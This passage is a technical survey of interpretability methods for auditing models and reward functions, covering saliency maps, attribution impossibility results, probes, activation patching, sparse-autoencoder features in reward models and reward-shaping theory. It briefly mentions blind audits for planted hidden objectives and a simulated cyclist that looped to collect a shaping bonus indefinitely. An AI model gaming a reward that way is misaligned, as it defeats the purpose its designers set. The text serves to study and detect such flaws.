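Measuring how often explanations mislead requires models for which we already know what features they depend on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. A model counted as spurious if adding the signal to images of other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the signal's class. It counted as normal if that share was below 10% for every signal and class.

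The experiments tested three families of explanation. The feature attribution methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation. Concept activation measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

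For feature attribution, they compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They measured visual similarity on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. Each pair of numbers below gives the spurious model's score first, then the normal model's.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
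| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

An auditor who saw a bright tag in one of these maps could conclude very little about whether the model relied on it. The maps do highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but maps of models that did not rely on the tag resembled the ideal map nearly as closely. The average gap was only 0.08, and for gradients on the dog images the normal model scored higher. Because these scores measure similarity rather than error rates, they do not show what share of models an auditor would misjudge.

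The table's results also apply only if the auditor has a tagged image, since a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. On untagged hand X-rays, the two models' maps did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. However, an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare with. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

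Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, without raising false alarms on normal models, if the user had defined those concepts. It missed the blur even when the user had defined it as a concept. Training-point ranking also required the user to pick an input containing the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Without an explanation, participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Unwarned participants who had SmoothGrad or concept activation gave it a median of 3, one point less than they gave the normal model. The explanations therefore lowered the ratings, but not enough to count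 as a rejection. After a warning, the median fell to 2 with concept activation and stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad and with training-point ranking.

### Why an attribution can fail to answer the question

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

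$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{b}\,f(b).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the function is a sum of separate terms for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a braking score is $x + h(z)$, where $z$ is the brightness of the light, from 0 to 1. The light's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. By linearity, the light's attribution depends only on $h$, and by completeness, it equals $h(0.8) - h(0)$. The values of $h$ at other brightnesses don't affect it.

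| Shape of $h$ | Light's attribution | Change in $f$ if the light dims to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| falls from 0 to −1 at $z=0.6$, then rises in a straight line to 1 at $z=1$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| rises from 0 to 1 at $z=0.5$, then stays there | 1 | 0 |

The first two functions both have an attribution of 0, although one ignores the light and the other responds strongly to dimming. The first and third have different attributions but respond to dimming in the same way.

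The theorem generalises this. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish functions that respond to a feature near the input from functions that do not, using only the attribution. Let sensitivity be the probability of flagging a function that responds, and specificity the probability of clearing one that does not, each in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the auditor uses,

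$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5, and flagging everything scores 1 + 0. The proof requires that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the model class is rich enough to include functions like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce such awkward functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then used attributions to judge which features the output was unusually sensitive to, and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients changed its results,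 and nobody can know in advance which baseline suits the task.

The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion or LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input), because none of these methods is complete. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes. At 0.8, it is 5 for the second function in the table and 0 for the other two. But it fails for larger changes: switching the light off would lower the third function's score by 1, even though its gradient at 0.8 is 0. In the experiments, these local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but on images they did no better than the other methods.

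Querying the model directly remains possible. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the auditor wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values of the feature never raises a false alarm, because the auditor reports a dependence only after observing one, and it succeeds with a probability of at least

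$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels. An auditor who already knows which edit to test, such as switching off the brake light, needs only one query per input.

### "Salient, so used" and "not salient, so unused"

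The more reliable of the two inferences people draw from saliency maps is that a salient feature is used. This is true in a weak sense, because if a feature's exact gradient, occlusion score or integrated gradient is nonzero, the output must change with that feature somewhere, either near the input or between the input and the baseline. The change may still be too small to matter, which could explain some of the false alarms in the planted-signal experiments. A model counted as normal there if adding the tag rarely switched its prediction, so the tag could still have shifted its scores slightly. A bright region may also not represent the concept a viewer sees in it, as with the Breakout tunnel.

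A policy can depend on a feature that attribution methods score at zero, so a zero score doesn't show that the feature is unused. Suppose a policy brakes only if a dashboard light is on. There is an obstacle ahead, and the light being off is the only reason the car doesn't brake. If the baseline is a dark dashboard, integrated gradients gives the light a score of zero, because it multiplies by the difference between the light's actual and baseline values. Shapley values and occlusion also give zero, because they compare "off" with "off". The gradient is zero too if the policy brakes only above some threshold of brightness.

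Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution for image classifiers cannot highlight an absent feature. They add that it can miss sensitivity to an object's size, its position or the overall colouring of an image. Attribution can also miss redundant features, as occlusion did on the "or" function.

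Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that reasonable-looking maps for individual images do not show that a model consistently avoids a spurious feature. Examining more maps helps only if some of the images contain the feature. If 1% of images contain a watermark, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

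As an alternative, Delzer and Bender tested Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that each group may reveal a different strategy. On images of handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red, it separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. They report that it struggles when the features are complex or when very few images break the correlation, which are the cases where an auditor would most need it.

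### Robot policies

Many robot policies are built on transformers, networks whose attention weights determine how much each part of the input feeds into the next layer. Using these weights as a saliency map takes little extra computation, but a large weight does not establish that that part of the input affects the action. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, propose a version of occlusion instead. They blur a random selection of image patches, record how much the robot's predicted action changes, and repeat this with about 100 selections. A patch's score is the average squared change in the action over the selections that included it.

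Blurring several patches at once can reveal features that single-patch occlusion misses. Suppose either the obstacle or the light is enough to make a car brake, and each patch independently has a 30% chance of being blurred. A patch's score is the probability that the action changes when that patch is blurred. The obstacle and the light each score 0.3, because the action changes only if both are blurred. An irrelevant patch scores 0.09, the chance that the obstacle and the light are both blurred. Single-patch occlusion would give all three a score of 0.

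Zhang and colleagues then calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches lay on things that should not matter, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. They tested the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which were absent from its training. The policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where this share was larger, with a correlation of −0.77.

The correlation of −0.77 is limited evidence that the background causes failures. It is the strongest of five correlations, each calculated with a different cut-off for "highest-scoring", and it pools familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar task could both lower success and spread the policy's sensitivity across the scene, which would produce the correlation even if the background never caused a failure.

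They also compared their maps with attention maps by disturbing the background in three ways. Changes in their maps correlated more closely with changes in the action, at 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Their method has a built-in advantage on this test because it calculates its scores from changes in the action. It is slow, taking about five seconds per frame compared with 0.08 for an ordinary prediction, and it needs someone to mark which parts of the image are irrelevant.

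In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use attention maps for diagnosis but do not treat them as causal evidence, and they add a direct test. Their modified policy receives a small picture of the object it should pick up. When they replaced the picture of the target cup with one of a distractor, the share of trials in which the robot chose the distractor rose from at most 1% to between 35% and 91%. The picture showed the cup's appearance but not its location, so the policy must have used appearance to choose.

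### Comparing whole trajectories

An auditor can study a reward function by comparing sequences of actions instead of pixels. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the user the average reward of each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The alternative comes from a real sequence of actions, so it cannot contain an impossible image, whereas blurring can create one.

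The method works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the learned reward and record what it does.
2. From each state in the recording, search for other sequences of actions.
3. Score each alternative on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original and novelty compared with earlier examples.
4. Show the user the best pair.

Wehner and colleagues tried this on a reward learned from demonstrations in one small grid world, where people must be rescued from a burning building. They used a neural network in place of human users, training it on 800 pairs described by 46 hand-made features and then having it predict the learned reward of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned much more from pairs found by the search than from random pairs, and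 the most helpful criterion was a large difference in reward.

These results show that the pairs contain usable information about a reward, but not that a person could use them to find a fault in it, because Wehner and colleagues did not test human users or a reward with a planted fault. The two trajectories in a pair also usually differ in several ways at once. For example, a swerving car gets closer to the next lane, turns its wheels and perhaps slows down, so the user has to guess which of these changes lowered the reward.

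Text allows finer control over what is changed. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) rewrites one of two responses along a chosen attribute, such as harmfulness, and records whether the reward model's preference flips. Repeating this over many comparisons measures the model's sensitivity to each attribute. Like other perturbation tests, this method has the weakness that a rewrite may change more than the chosen attribute.

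Attribution can also divide a reward model's score among the layers of its network instead of the words of its input. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with contributions that add up exactly to the score. According to its documentation, these attributions are purely observational and can differ from the effect of intervening on the same components.

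## Probing and intervening on internal representations

Saliency maps attribute an output to parts of the input. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes from those it receives. Probes can show whether the activations contain information about a feature, such as the brake light, and intervening on them can show whether the output depends on it.

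### Training and checking a probe

To train a linear probe for the light $z$, the auditor runs the finished network on many frames, records the activations $h$ at one layer, notes whether the light was on, and fits

$$P(z=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Fitting changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the network stays fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on frames not used for fitting, which should be well above the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

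A high score can come from the probe instead of the network. Much of the research on this concerns language, where *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. Such a probe could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, one word at a time, even if the network represented nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the whole text accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on the new labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success is the probe's own work. Then

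$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 96% on the real task and 71% on the control. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points and the large probe's is 5, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the network encodes the property, and low selectivity leaves the question open.

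*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise. A more useful control matches the shortcut the probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. AUC is the probability of ranking a random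 success above a random failure. The same control would suit a video reward model, where a probe for task progress might be using elapsed time.

A control with random labels doesn't show whether a probe is detecting the feature under study or another feature correlated with it. In the braking data, obstacle and light match in 98% of frames, so a probe for the light would be 98% accurate even if the activations encoded only the obstacle. The auditor has to score the probe on the mismatched frames, where a probe that relied on the obstacle would always be wrong.

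### A network that carries the light and ignores it

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present. For example, a network might have two internal units, $h_1 = x+z$ and $h_2 = x-z$, and brake if their sum exceeds 1.5.

| Obstacle $x$ | Light $z$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | drives on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | brakes |
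| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | drives on |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | brakes |

A linear probe can recover the light $z$ perfectly, since $z = (h_1-h_2)/2$. But the network brakes based on the sum $h_1+h_2$, which is always $2x$, where $x$ encodes the obstacle, so it brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. An auditor who relied on the probe would report that the policy depends on the light, a spurious feature that has no effect on it.

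### Erasing, patching and steering

Erasure removes a feature's direction from the activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

In the example, the light's direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Erasing it when both features are present turns $(2,0)$ into $(1,1)$, and the network still brakes, which correctly indicates that it did not need the light. If erasure does change the output, the network needed something in that direction on that input, but not necessarily the feature the auditor had in mind. A direction fitted to ordinary braking data would largely encode the obstacle, so erasing it would stop the car from braking by removing a legitimate reason to brake.

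Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. If the action changes, the patched activations carry a difference between the two inputs that affects the action. The two inputs should therefore differ only in the feature under test.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$. This shows that the output *can* respond to that direction, but it is weaker evidence that the output does so in ordinary use. Suppose the auditor's estimate of the light's direction is slightly off, at $(1,-0.9)$. Switching the light on moves the activations about one unit along this direction, which adds 0.1 to the sum of the two activations, too little to change the output. Steering with $\alpha=20$ raises the sum by 2, and the car brakes on an empty road.

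All three methods can produce activations that no real input would. For example, patching only $h_1$ from a frame with the obstacle alone into a frame with both obstacle and light changes the activations to $(1,0)$, which is not in the table. The sum falls to 1 and the car stops braking, so the patch seems to show that the light matters. Patching both units together would have given the right answer.

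Redundancy causes the opposite error. Editing one pathway at a time can hide a real dependence, as with the "or" policy's inputs.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze policies, trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 area. The policy was tested in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including how far away the cheese was, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The policy therefore seemed to pursue both goals, depending on the maze.

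About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, each roughly a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced these eleven grids with the same grids from other mazes. The most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% measures the effect of whatever else the grids carry, so the cheese's position accounts for most of their influence but not all of it. The 40% doesn't measure how often the policy follows the cheese, because the next step toward the cheese is often the same after its position changes.

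Steering the network by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to 5.5 often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 13 × 13 mazes, chose a target square and averaged the policy's probability of taking each step on the direct path there. The average was 0.647 when they edited one grid of activations and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting cheese on the target worked better, so the network probably has other ways of detecting cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were also harder to reach.

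This is good evidence that the policy uses an internal representation of the intended goal. But an auditor who stopped there would have approved a policy that runs to an empty corner in many mazes. Mini and colleagues identified circuits only for the cheese, and it took behavioural tests to show that the policy also heads for the corner.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* reports a similar experiment on a CoinRun agent. The researchers grouped the activations of one layer into a few recurring patterns, looked at the game images that activated each one most, and found patterns for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that ended in death by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes stayed about the same.

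The edit was therefore precise but incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the unedited agent died by buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% of the resulting increase in buzzsaw deaths, and further attempts could not get much past 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. An auditor who used the edit to measure the agent's reliance on buzzsaws would have underestimated it by more than half.

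The agent's estimate of future reward also responded to coins. It once jumped from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version of the same game, and those agents ran past coins. Finding a coin detector in a network therefore does not show that the policy seeks coins.

### A language model in a grid world

Agents built on language models are harder to study this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received each grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time.

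On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network trained to predict each square's contents from the activations was right for 75.7% of squares, and a linear probe was right for 39.1%. The larger probe may compute some of the answer itself rather than read it from the activations, so a control task would be especially useful here. The decoded maps usually marked the true goal square as the goal, but also marked its neighbours. The single best guess was less than two squares off on average.

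The decoded maps helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was often heading for a goal whose location it had slightly wrong. But a grid offers only four moves, and often two of them are equally good, which weakens this evidence.

Arghal and colleagues patched activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct step. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the step the model chose. Patching every layer at once did change it, if the patch covered the text of the grid or the point just before the answer. In 144 control runs where both grids had the same correct step, patching left the model's choice unchanged. They conclude that the information is spread over many layers. However, patching every layer over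 the whole grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so a success there reveals little about where or how the model represents the goal.

A purely behavioural test found the clearest spurious influence. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in grids that had no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A probe for the goal's position would not have revealed this, because it does not measure the influence of keys.

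### Splitting a reward among the layers

Reward models are simpler in one respect, because their output is a single number. In a reward model built on a transformer, the last step multiplies the final activations by a fixed list of weights $w$ and adds a constant:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{final}} + b.$$

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part called an MLP, which processes each word separately. Both add their output to a running total, so

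$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\big),$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the starting value from the input text. Substituting this into the first equation splits the reward into one contribution per part:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot\text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot\text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b.$$

The split is exact, apart from a final rescaling step that *reward-lens* treats as part of $w$. But it doesn't show how changing a part would affect the reward. Suppose layer 1 detects politeness and writes the result in a direction that $w$ ignores, and layer 2 uses that result to add 3 to the reward. Removing layer 1's output would lower the reward by 3, even though the split gives layer 1 a contribution of 0 and layer 2 a contribution of 3.

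*reward-lens* compares contributions with patching effects in two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. For each of the 64 parts, it calculates the contribution and then patches in the part's activations from the worse response to the same prompt. The rank correlation between the sizes of the contribution and the patching effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, whereas the library's other measurements cover about 695 pairs per model. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. These results show that contributions can be a poor guide to causal effects, but three pairs per model are too few to estimate how poor they usually are.

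On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31). *reward-lens* attributes the difference to redundancy in the late layers and to their dependence on the early ones. Across helpfulness pairs, swapping the entire worse response for the better one changed Skywork's score by only 6.4 on average, so an effect nearly five times as large from patching one MLP suggests another reason. Two different responses don't line up word by word, and mixing their activations probably produced a state the model never reaches on real text. The library includes a check that flags patched activations that lie far from ordinary ones.

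The library also steers with directions for six concepts. On Skywork, adding the agreement direction raised the reward by about 1.0 per unit. The confidence direction raised it by 0.77 and the hedging direction by 0.71. Since confidence and hedging are opposites, their directions probably share something other than the concepts they are named after. All six effects are between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and $w$, as expected if the added vector reaches the last step almost unchanged. In that case, steering adds little information beyond the cosine.

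### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. One common version computes

$$a = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-c)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + c,$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active, or have a language model do so, and give it a name.

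In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such features to measure and reduce reward models' preference for formatting. They wrote 500 responses in two versions, with and without Markdown formatting, and chose the ten features that responded to the formatting most strongly and consistently. They set these ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. The correct answer is better formatted than the wrong one in the Easy part of the test set, worse formatted in the Hard part, and formatted the same way in the Normal part. The table gives a Skywork model's accuracy in percent.

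| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

Across six reward models, zeroing the features raised accuracy on the Hard part by 7.3 points and lowered it on the Easy part by 5.1. Both changes are consistent with the features carrying a preference for formatting. But the gap between Easy and Hard only shrank from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the preference remained. An auditor can conclude that these features contribute to the preference, but not that they are its only cause.

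For the last row, Sun and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain responses from the activations. This seems to have turned the model's preference for formatting into one against it, and it also made the model worse at judging content, as the Normal column shows. Sun and colleagues attribute this to formatting and content sharing the same directions.

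Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activations correlate with length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fix each one, under 2% of neurons in total, at its median value. The effects on the reward models were small. For one model, accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was better rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, whereas subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.1%. On the Hard part of the formatting test, one model gained 1.9 points and the other lost 0.8. But chatbots trained on the edited models' preferences had length-adjusted win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher. The direct effects may be weak because a neuron can correlate with length without influencing the score, or because many other neurons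 carry the same information.

Developers can also build the sparse features into the reward model. The model in Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, called SARM, calculates its score directly from them:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\,a_i.$$

Raising the weight $w_i$ changes the score only when feature $i$ is active, and by a known amount. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, scores for safe answers to dangerous prompts rose and other scores hardly moved. The design didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a larger Skywork model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

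SARM's arithmetic is transparent, but the names of its features are guesses. GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations". The examples that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite stock phrases, SARM may be rewarding politeness rather than ethics. Adding such phrases to responses would test this.

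### Features that nobody has named

An ordinary probe can't find a feature that nobody suspects, because someone has to supply labels for it. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so an auditor can rank their features first and then work out what they represent. Auditors in blind trials have used these features to look for planted objectives.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, rank 16,384 features of a reward model by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers in safety data:

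$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}.$$

Here $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the feature's total activation over the chosen and the rejected answers, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rates how relevant the top features are to safety, and Shi and colleagues keep 32. To test these features, they flipped the labels of the 5% of training pairs that scored highest on them and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Flipping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. The features therefore identify the pairs from which the reward model learns safety, but the experiment doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on those features, because it changes the data and not the features.

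The features that SAFER discards may be the ones that matter for an audit. SAFER uses GPT-4o's ratings to remove patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, and spurious features are patterns of this kind.

Ranking features by how well they separate high-reward from low-reward solutions can also mislead. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. Some features separated the two groups very well, but they mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, not whether its reasoning was good. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases also separated the groups, with an AUC of 0.83. Three cues alone (length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed final answer)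 gave 0.70. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues had also picked the features for their ability to separate the groups and then measured the separation on the same data. Features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text showed no such separation.

An inactive feature is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. If a "flattery" feature is inactive on a response, an auditor cannot conclude that the model detected no flattery there. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals.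 Features in larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new texts on average.

The CoinRun experiments suggest that training on narrow data makes a policy more likely to depend on spurious features and makes those features harder to find with this kind of search. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the network's features interpretable when it was trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% when it was trained on 100. The agent trained on 100 levels completed less than two thirds of new levels, and its features often focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level took. However, the researchers could partly guess which network they were rating, and *Understanding RL Vision* calls the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven".

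## When two reward functions count as the same: potential shaping and the EPIC distance

An auditor who has a trusted reference reward can compare its outputs with the reward model's instead of interpreting internal features. Subtracting one output from the other for each transition is a poor way to compare them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the difference can be large when two rewards lead to the same behaviour and small when they lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise. A learned reward of 100 for each delivery differs from the true one by 99 but leads to the same behaviour. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for each delivery differ by only 0.002, but a robot optimised for the second would avoid delivering anything.

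The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It raises a false alarm if the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. It can also miss a fault in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as it should, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

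Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. The distance is unaffected by differences that cannot change which policies are optimal, most importantly potential shaping.

### Why potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged

Developers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus indefinitely.

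Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that avoid this problem. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For the cyclist, this could be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving towards the goal earns a bonus, and moving away again costs about as much. To find the effect on the return, add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

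$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't change because it doesn't choose the starting state. If $\Phi(s_0) = 5$, two policies with returns of 10 and 8 now have returns of 5 and 3, and the first is still better by 2. The optimal policies therefore stay the same. When episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the last term doesn't vanish, and guaranteeing the same optimal policies requires a further condition, such as all episodes ending in the same state.

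Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward can make the wrong policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, more changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out the full set.

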